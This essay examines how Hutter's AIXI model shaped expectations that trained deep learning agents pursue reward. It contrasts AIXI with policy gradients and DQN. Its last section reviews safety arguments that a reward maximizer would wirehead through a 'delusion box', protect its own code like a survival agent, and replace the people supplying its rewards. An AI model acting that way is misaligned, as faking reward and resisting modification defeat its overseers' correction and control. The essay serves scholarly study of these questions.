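# How the AIXI reward-maximizer picture shaped expectations about trained deep learning agents

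## Reward inside the agent and reward in training

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It picks each action by calculating which one will bring the most reward over the rest of its life. No computer can do this calculation, but the model gave researchers an exact description of what a supremely capable machine might be, and some used it to work out how such a machine could become dangerous. An expectation developed around this work that agents trained on reward would also pursue reward, as AIXI does.

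Developers make the AI systems of the 2020s by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). The training procedure shifts the weights a little at a time, and reward determines the direction of each shift. In AIXI, by contrast, reward is part of the calculation that picks an action, so AIXI pursues reward by definition. That definition can't settle whether a trained network pursues reward, because training uses reward to build the network that picks the actions.

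### Agents, environments, policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from a numerical score on what it did, without anyone showing it the right answer. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, distinguishes the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent acts, the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Rewards can be rare. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

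*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from histories to actions, where a history lists every past action, observation and reward. The definition doesn't specify how the function computes its output, so a policy can be a lookup table, a program that searches through thousands of possible futures, or a neural network that turns a camera image into a motor command in one pass. Two policies can therefore take all the same actions but compute them in completely different ways.

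The textbook describes rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time". This is unobjectionable as a statement of the problem that a designer wants solved. But "seeks" can also be read as describing what goes on inside a trained agent, and that is a substantive claim.

### How AIXI chooses an action

For AIXI both readings are correct. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called reward "credit" and gave the system the task of maximizing the sum of its future credits. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version of the action rule in one line:

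$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the action in cycle $k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and reward that follow it, and $m$ is the agent's last cycle. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

$U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, and $q$ is a program for it. Given a sequence of actions, $q$ prints a sequence of observations and rewards, so each program is a complete hypothesis about the world, including how the world produces rewards. The condition under the sum limits it to programs whose output matches both everything the agent has seen so far and the particular future being considered. AIXI learns by permanently dropping from the sum any program whose output conflicts with experience.

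Each surviving program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing the program by flipping a coin for every bit, which for a ten-bit program is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The weighting makes simple worlds more likely than complicated ones without ruling the complicated ones out. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter gave the example of a data sequence that so far consists of a hundred ones. "Print one, forever" is a very short program that fits. "Print a hundred ones, then a hundred zeros" also fits, but it is longer and gets less weight, so the prediction strongly favours a one as the next digit.

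AIXI ranks actions by the total reward from now until the end, $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$, which is written to the left of the programs. The programs predict these rewards before the environment delivers any of them.

The alternating max and sum signs turn the predictions into a plan. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the agent's best reply. They alternate in order of time because the agent will see the result of its first action before choosing its second, and a good plan uses that result. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's. With only two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible futures after ten cycles and about $10^{30}$ after fifty.

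The remaining symbol, $m$, is the horizon. An agent with a near horizon takes the reward at hand, while an agent with a distant one will give up reward now for more later. Many versions of AIXI replace the fixed cut-off with discounting, which makes rewards count for less the further off they are. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, point out that there is no uniquely correct way to trade near reward against far reward, so whoever specifies the agent has to pick one. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. Another agent may still collect more reward in a particular environment.

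AIXI cannot be computed because the innermost sum in its definition ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing their next symbol. No general method can distinguish a program that is slow to print a symbol from one that will never print one; this is the halting problem. In 2012 Hutter therefore called AIXI only "limit-computable", meaning that some program could produce a stream of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody watching would know when it had settled. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that by default AIXI is not even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either will then do, establishing that they tie is hard. Second, with an infinite discounted future, the usual definition of value conditions on the agent surviving forever. They recovered limit computability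 for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, with value defined step by step.

Making AIXI computable does not make it practical. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so each cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even at $l = 100$, a tiny program by ordinary standards, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

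### How a policy gradient trains a network

Policy-gradient methods need neither the programs nor the tree. They start with a network whose outputs are partly random, let it act, and make whatever preceded high reward more probable. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the original family of rules and named it REINFORCE. In current notation the update is

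$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. $G$ is the total reward that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, typically a running estimate of the usual reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

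In each round of training, the current policy runs some episodes, the trainer records every situation, action and reward, and an update changes the weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the update rule without a baseline makes a trajectory more likely if its rewards add up to a positive number and less likely otherwise. With a baseline $b$, the update depends on whether the total reward $G$ was higher than expected. The difference $G-b$ is called the "advantage".

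Reward appears in this rule only inside $G$, which multiplies a change to the weights. It does not appear in the policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which depends only on the weights and the current situation. In Williams's definitions, too, each unit draws its output from a distribution that depends on its input and weights, and the reinforcement signal arrives afterwards and is used to adjust the weights. When training stops, $G$, $b$ and $\alpha$ are no longer used and the policy keeps acting as before, whereas AIXI could not rank actions without its reward term.

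Some reinforcement learning methods fall between these two. In Q-learning, the agent learns to estimate the future reward for each available action and chooses by comparing the estimates, so its choice depends on a quantity derived from reward. *Policy Gradient Theorem, REINFORCE Algorithm*, a course lecture at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, contrasts this with a policy-gradient controller, which is just a function and involves no such values. Many policy-gradient systems also train a second network, a critic, to predict reward, but the critic usually supplies the baseline during training, and the policy can act without it.

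The same rule trains language models, where the policy is the model and its actions are the pieces of text it produces. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward in the basic set-up combines the score from a reward model, a separate network that rates the output, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. The update uses both numbers, but neither has to appear in the text the model reads.

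A policy-gradient network can represent reward. Designers can give it past rewards as input. It can also learn to predict its reward by itself, if doing so helps produce the behaviour that the updates favour, and it could then use that prediction to choose its actions. The update rule allows this but does not require it, and Alex Turner's later argument that trained agents mostly will not pursue reward starts from that fact.

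### One button, two agents

A small example illustrates the difference. In each episode, an agent can either do a task for a reward of 1 or press a button for a reward of 10. The designers want it to do the task, so pressing the button is a toy case of wireheading, which means securing the reward signal itself instead of the outcomes it should track.

The planner has never pressed the button and doesn't know whether it works. Suppose that two programs fit its experience so far, one in which the button does nothing and one in which it gives a reward of 10, and that the second program is two bits longer. The second program then gets a quarter of the first one's weight, so the probability that the button works is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. The expected reward from pressing is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for the task, so the planner presses the button at the first opportunity.

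If the planner thought the chance was only 5 percent, a press would have an expected reward of 0.5 and, with a single episode to go, it would do the task. With more episodes left, a press can be worthwhile even at low probabilities. Assume that the button either always yields the reward or never does, so that one press reveals which. With $N$ episodes left, testing the button gives up at most one unit of reward and may bring in 10 per episode from then on, so a test has the higher expected reward whenever the probability exceeds $1/(9N+1)$. At $N = 3$ that threshold is 1 in 28, so 5 percent is enough. At $N = 100$ it is 1 in 901. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the way AIXI explores, without a separate curiosity term, because an action that resolves a useful uncertainty has a high expected reward in the long run.

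The other agent is about the simplest policy that a policy gradient can train. It has two adjustable numbers, one for each action, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities, so raising one number relative to the other makes its action more likely. The agent initially presses the button with probability 0.001. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no baseline, and in this case the button is certain to work.

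Over 100 episodes, the chance that this policy never presses the button is $0.999^{100}$, about 90 percent. In those runs, the button's reward of 10 never enters an update, so the final weights would be identical if the reward were 10,000. Each update uses the task's reward of 1 and makes doing the task slightly more probable and pressing the button slightly less probable.

Now suppose the agent presses the button once. The update raises the button's number by 0.1 × 10 × 0.999, or about 1, and lowers the task's number by the same amount. This multiplies the odds of pressing by about 7.4, raising the probability from 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent. Presses are still rare, but each one makes the next more likely. Ignoring the small decreases from task episodes in between, a second press raises the probability to about 5 percent, a third to 26 percent and a fourth to 61 percent.

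Given enough episodes, then, the agent usually presses the button at least once. If the probability of pressing stayed at 0.001, the chance of at least one press in 5,000 episodes would be 99.3 percent. But the rewarded task episodes reduce that probability to about half its starting value, so the chance of at least one press is about 97 percent. With a baseline equal to the task's usual reward of 1, the task episodes would not change the probability of pressing, and the chance would remain 99.3 percent.

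| Initial chance of pressing, per episode | No press in 100 episodes | No press in 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.5% |

All three rows have the same rewards, update rule and best policy. They differ in how often the policy happens to try the button, and that difference alone determines which policies end up pressing it. Williams assumed that the learner's search comes from randomness in its own outputs. The planner in the example explores because it calculates that exploring is worthwhile, whereas the policy explores by chance and can learn only from payoffs it has happened to receive.

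However, Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that increases expected reward, and this average includes the button from the first episode. Of every thousand episodes at the start, roughly 999 lower the button's number by 0.0001 each and one raises it by about 1, so the mean effect is positive, around 0.0009 per episode. The average update therefore moves the agent toward the 10, even though most updates move it away. In a single run of 100 episodes, an engineer will most likely see an agent that does its task a little more reliably every day.

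The policy in this example consists of two numbers, whereas the weights of a real network serve many situations at once, so reward for pressing one kind of button may well make the network more likely to press another. Real networks also don't start from an arbitrary 0.001. A network that has already learned a great deal about buttons and rewards may try buttons much more often than an untrained one would. Both differences affect how much the network explores and in which direction, and the result in the example depends mostly on exploration.

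### Three meanings of "the agent maximizes reward"

The sentence can be read as a claim that the training procedure aims at reward. This is true of policy-gradient methods almost by construction. Williams stated the objective as a search through all possible weight settings for one that maximizes expected reinforcement. But *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the gradient is only a local direction in weight space and does not guarantee the best policy overall. The policy that spent 100 episodes on its task without finding the button was produced by a procedure that aimed at maximum reward throughout.

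Calling an agent a reward-maximizer can also be a claim about its behaviour, that its actions bring in as much reward as possible or close to it. This can be checked by adding up scores, without knowing how the agent works inside. The softmax policy comes close after enough button presses. It then behaves just like a planner that knows the button works, although it contains only two numbers and has no representation of reward, buttons or the future. Similarly, high reward in training is good evidence that an agent is competent at whatever earned the reward, but it doesn't show why the agent acts as it does.

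Finally, the sentence can mean that the agent wants reward: it picks actions because it expects them to bring reward, and would pick others if it expected otherwise. AIXI wants reward in this sense, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness, because it ranks its actions by expected reward. If someone tells the planner that the button has been disconnected, and it believes this, it goes back to the task at once. The softmax policy has no input that could carry this information, so it would keep pressing until many unrewarded episodes had trained it to stop. Without a baseline, even those episodes would have no effect, because a reward of zero produces an update of zero, and only the occasional rewarded task episode would slowly shift the policy back towards the task.

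A large neural network could resemble either of them. It has room for a model of the world, beliefs about what its trainers reward, and some form of planning, as well as many habits that happened to score well. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning implicitly learn to make decisions the way AIXI does.

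## AIXI, universal intelligence and DeepMind's first agents, 2000–2015

In an April 2000 paper, Hutter presented AIXI as a theory of intelligence in general. He claimed that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function, a numerical measure of how well a system achieves its goal. He wrote that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans, but that designers usually know neither the exact utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI therefore weighs every computable environment and receives utility from the environment as reward. Hutter then restated several standard problems, including sequence prediction, strategic games and learning from examples, as problems of collecting reward.

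In the same paper, Hutter ranked all possible agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top. He published a second paper that December, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and a book in 2005, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The theory used reward as a general-purpose way to specify a task.

### A score for any agent

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Together they turned Hutter's ranking into a numerical measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

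To turn their definition of intelligence into a formula, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give any agent a goal. People can explain tasks to each other in words, but not to a dog, and Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that every machine understands language. They used reward instead, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to maximize the reward it receives, while the environment determines what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. They acknowledged that the goal is fixed in this narrow sense, though flexible in a broader one. They added that an agent with no goal might still be intelligent in some abstract way, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

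The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments count the most, as in AIXI's formula.

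Three of Legg and Hutter's toy environments show how the score works. In the first, the agent chooses up or down and earns a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The second is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down and receives 16 times the reward that resting would give in the same cycle. In the third, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads, and the best guess is always one.

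The table gives the expected total reward of three agents that already know the rules. The complexities of 3, 4 and 5 bits are invented. The rewards in all three environments halve every cycle so that the total stays below 1.

| Agent | Alternation (3 bits) | Slide (4 bits) | Coins (5 bits) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| Maximizes only the next reward | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.041 |
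| Plans two cycles ahead | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.049 |

The agent in the last row scores 0.250/8 + 0.167/16 + 0.250/32, or about 0.049. The agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs the slide and does worse there than an agent acting at random, but it scores higher overall because it does better in the other two environments.

Nobody can compute the full sum, since it covers infinitely many environments and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents by argument. They placed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue plays only chess, and chess is complex enough to have little weight in the sum. They left open where a human would rank, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. AIXI has the highest possible score because they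 derived the measure from Hutter's ranking.

The simplicity weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter argued that intelligence tests already depend on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights also depend on which universal machine runs the programs. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But even ten extra bits of complexity would divide an environment's weight by 1,024 and could change which of two ordinary agents scores higher.

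The score depends only on an agent's actions, and Legg and Hutter allowed the agent to be anything, even a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. A network that took the same actions as AIXI would therefore get the same score whether or not reward was its goal.

### An AIXI that runs on a workstation

Two years later, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described an agent that kept AIXI's structure and could run on an ordinary computer. Hutter was a co-author, as was David Silver, who later helped propose the hypothesis that reward is enough. Like AIXI, the agent, MC-AIXI, has one part that predicts and another that plans, but both are computable.

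For prediction, they replaced the sum over all programs with a sum over prediction suffix trees. The agent stores its history, including its rewards, as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree uses the most recent bits to predict the probability that the next bit is a 1. One tree might use only the last bit if it is a 1, but the last two bits if it is a 0. For each context that a tree distinguishes, the agent counts the zeros, $a$, and the ones, $b$, that have followed it, and estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. If three ones and one zero have followed a context, the estimate is 3.5/5, or 70 percent.

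As with AIXI's programs, simpler trees get more weight. The number of possible trees grows so fast with their depth that no computer could average over them one by one, but an existing algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact average in time proportional to the depth. Several of the tests used trees 96 bits deep. At that depth, the agent can learn only patterns that show up in the 96 most recent bits, whereas AIXI considers every computable pattern.

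For planning, the researchers replaced the complete tree of futures with a sample. In their version of Pacman, the agent has four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations per cycle, which gives about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible futures over four cycles, ignoring differences in reward. MC-AIXI simulated 500 of them. Each simulation starts with actions that have looked promising or that the agent has rarely tried, and the prediction model generates the observations and rewards. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the agent continues with random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate of the value of every action along the way. After the last simulation, it takes the action with the highest estimate. With unlimited simulations, these estimates would converge on the values that exact planning gives under the same prediction model.

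MC-AIXI is therefore a reward maximizer in the strict sense. It predicts its future reward bits and chooses actions by comparing the totals.

Veness and colleagues tested their agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. On eight, which included small mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a three-card version of poker, it came close to the best possible performance. It needed from 2,500 cycles of experience in a maze to 5 million in poker, and took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds to choose an action. It matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the researchers compared them.

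One of the eight problems shows the value of planning several steps ahead. The agent sits facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Listening reveals the tiger's position with 85 percent accuracy, but only while the agent is seated, and it must stand up before opening a door. MC-AIXI earned an average reward of 3.97 per cycle. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tried each first action and then acted at random, the average fell to −0.97. On the other seven problems the difference was at most 0.05. The researchers suspected that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of these tests.

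Pacman, the ninth problem, was much larger, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent could sense only the walls next to it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of food nearby. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although this would have increased its reward.

AIXI's exploration follows from its planning, but MC-AIXI looked at most 12 cycles ahead while learning, and the benefits of exploring often come later than that. The researchers therefore made it take random actions as well, frequently at first and less often over time. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real-world images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), which calls MC-AIXI the first practical approximation of AIXI, extended the prediction method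 with logical descriptions of the agent's situation.

### DeepMind and the Atari games

Legg completed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. According to Hutter, it won a $10,000 prize, and Veness and colleagues recommended it as an accessible overview of AIXI. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, who had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg's short biography on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, describes his work as theoretical models of super intelligent machines.

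Legg continued that work at DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which gives his DeepMind address, he and Veness set out to turn the uncomputable score into a practical test. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. The paper is direct evidence that one of DeepMind's founders saw the AIXI tradition as relevant to building such machines.

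Veness, then at the University of Alberta, also helped to create a more practical test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that let a learning program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the game's score. In their introduction, Bellemare and colleagues cite Hutter's book and Legg's thesis among the theories of general AI. They saw some potential in Legg and Veness's test, but they thought interesting environments were hard to specify mathematically and preferred games that people had already designed for other people.

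"The Arcade Learning Environment" (2013) reports results for agents tuned on five Atari games and tested on 50 others. Some agents learned from experience, while others searched ahead, using the game software as a perfect model. The searching agents beat both the learners and some simple fixed strategies in 49 of the 55 games. In Asterix, the best of them scored 290,700, compared with 987 for the best learner. It took about 15 seconds to choose each action, though. The method also relied on a perfect copy of the game to search in, which isn't available for a real environment.

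In Tennis and two other games, doing nothing scored best because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. An agent can therefore get the best score without having any goal.

DeepMind's own Atari agent learned from experience. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames the agent has seen, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For each available action, the network outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but during training it chose actions at random, all the time at first and 10 percent of the time later.

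The network learns by making its estimates consistent with each other. Suppose it gives an action a Q-value of 5, the action brings a reward of 1, and the best Q-value in the next situation is 6. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, the first estimate should have been 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the update moves it a little towards that number. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million experiences and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order can be unstable.

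"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) used the same network design and learning method for seven games, training a separate network on each. It compared the networks with a human expert who had practised each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN, average | Human expert, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
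| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat all previous methods on six of the games and the human expert on three. It was furthest behind the expert on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to these games requiring strategies that extend over a long time. DeepMind published a follow-up in *Nature* in 2015. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to a 2020 system.

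DQN is much simpler than AIXI. It computes all its Q-values in a single pass through the network, without modeling the game, averaging over possible worlds or simulating futures before it acts. But like other Q-learning agents, it chooses actions by comparing estimates of future reward, which places it between AIXI and a policy-gradient network. These estimates change with events in the game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before the agent's torpedo hit the enemy and then fell back.

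A trained DQN pursues reward in a weaker sense than AIXI does. DQN uses reward only to update the network, as policy-gradient methods do, so if someone disconnected the score after training, the network would keep making the same moves. MC-AIXI's history includes its rewards, so as long as it kept learning, it would come to predict that its usual actions no longer produced reward.

Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 when training DQN, instead of using the actual score, so that they could keep the same settings for every game. They noted that the agent therefore couldn't tell large rewards from small ones. In the button example, a press worth 10 and a task worth 1 would both have counted as 1, so DQN would have had no reason to prefer the button.

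### How much the lineage explains

MC-AIXI is based directly on Hutter's theory, but there is much less evidence that the theory influenced DQN. Mnih and colleagues cite 26 works, none of them by Legg or Hutter. Four have Veness as a co-author and are cited for the Atari platform, earlier results on it and the method of evaluation. AIXI's only documented influence on DQN was therefore through the choice of test. AIXI was one of several influences on that choice, since Bellemare and colleagues also mention existing competitions in general game playing and reinforcement learning.

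Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon when they designed DQN's learning method. TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro, reached a superhuman level at backgammon through reinforcement learning and games against itself. They combined its approach with Q-learning, for which they cite a 1992 paper, and with the use of stored experiences, which Long-Ji Lin had tried in 1993. All of this work is older than AIXI, as is the first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, from which Legg and Hutter took their framework of agents, environments and rewards. Legg and Hutter said that the framework was not new. AIXI and DQN resemble each other partly because both draw on this earlier work in reinforcement learning.

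Neuroscience provided another reason to study learning from reward. In the 1990s, researchers found that the activity of dopamine neurons resembled the prediction errors from which programs like TD-Gammon learn. That finding did not draw on AIXI, and Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, had trained in neuroscience. Someone would probably have trained a deep network on Atari scores around 2013 even if Hutter had never written about AIXI.

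AIXI research and DeepMind's first agents are linked more strongly by people than by methods. Silver worked on both MC-AIXI and DQN. Veness later joined DeepMind, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists his e-mail address there, which began with "aixi". Hutter also became a senior research scientist at DeepMind. The company evidently valued people who knew the theory, but hiring them doesn't make its trained networks approximations of AIXI.

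The lineage probably influenced how people interpreted these agents more than how DeepMind built them. If intelligence is the ability to collect reward in many environments, and AIXI is the perfect case, then a network that learns seven games from their scores looks like an early step towards AIXI. That is a fair description of the network's behaviour. But neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor the DQN results support the easy further assumption that a more capable network would also choose its actions for the sake of reward, as AIXI does.

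## What safety researchers deduced from reward-maximizing agents, 2011–2020

While DeepMind was training networks on Atari games, a few researchers were working out what AIXI would do if someone could build it, and they repeatedly concluded that it would wirehead. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the word to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward area of a rat's brain and let the rat stimulate it by pressing a lever. The rats pressed the lever again and again and even neglected food (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014, *Exploratory Engineering in AI*).

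The researchers' deductions are about agents that rank actions by expected reward, as AIXI does. Applying them to a trained network requires assuming that training produces such an agent. Nobody proved this between 2011 and 2020, and it was an unstated assumption in some of the best-known works.

### The delusion box

AIXI receives its observations and rewards from outside and can't alter them before they arrive. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau dropped this restriction by placing a device called the delusion box between the environment and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary move with a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. The box starts with a program that changes nothing.

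Ring and Orseau compared four agents. Like AIXI, each predicts the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected total, but each agent totals a different quantity.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, when faking those observations is quicker than earning them |
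| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Yes, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because its own program can teach it little |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compares two expected rewards. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

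$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91 percent sure. These are upper limits. For example, an agent that expected 0.5 from honest work in every world, and nothing from a failed attempt to use the box, would switch at 50 percent.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If a goal takes ten steps to reach honestly but three faked observations would satisfy it, the agent will prefer faking when it thinks the chance of success is above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8 percent.

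Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" and "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could. They also assumed that the agent had already explored enough to assign the box a high probability. Given that assumption, it is hard to dispute their deduction that a reward maximizer would choose the box, because it expects more reward from the box than from its task.

They compared the result to drug use, with one difference. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the world.

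An agent that still observes the world can protect its source of reward. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the environment can only replace that code with a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output zero. Once an agent has used the box to set its reward to 1, it receives that reward exactly when its original code is intact. An agent designed only to survive has the same utility function. The task that the reward was supposed to encourage no longer affects the agent's behavior.

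Ring and Orseau intended this to apply beyond mathematics. They called the delusion box "an abstraction for what may happen in the real world" and wrote that optimal real-world reinforcement-learning agents with access to one can "behave precisely like survival agents". They thought it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from a learning agent. But such an agent learns as AIXI does, by discarding hypotheses that conflict with experience, and its rule for choosing actions is fixed from the start. They did not discuss networks whose weights change in response to reward.

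In Ring and Orseau's paper, "reinforcement-learning agent" means a planner that need not be computable. Engineers also use the term for DQN or a two-number softmax policy, which makes the difference between these agents easy to miss. The *Delusion box* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives the result for "a reinforcement-learning agent" whose utility function depends purely on its inputs. Ring and Orseau's agent has such a function by definition, but the softmax policy has no utility function.

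### When people supply the reward

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), from the same conference, makes a broader claim about agents far more intelligent than people, such as might result from repeated self-improvement. Dewey wrote that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only "define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards", and that this goal does not match human goals.

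Dewey's sentence covers every real-world use of reinforcement learning, so it includes both the premise about training and the deduction. It is true of an agent whose designer writes a decision rule that maximizes reward, as Hutter did, but not necessarily of a network whose training merely uses reward to adjust its weights.

According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever part of their environment generates their rewards. If people supply the rewards, the agent will try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. Dewey proposed a value learner instead, an agent that doesn't know at first what is valuable and treats what it observes as evidence. A user's thumbs-up is evidence of what the user wants, and forging one would provide no new information. This works only if the designers can specify what counts as evidence.

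Muehlhauser and Hibbard also describe a solution that Hibbard proposed in 2012. His agent has some advance knowledge of its environment and uses, instead of a reward, a utility function defined on its own model of the world. He was thinking of how most people avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

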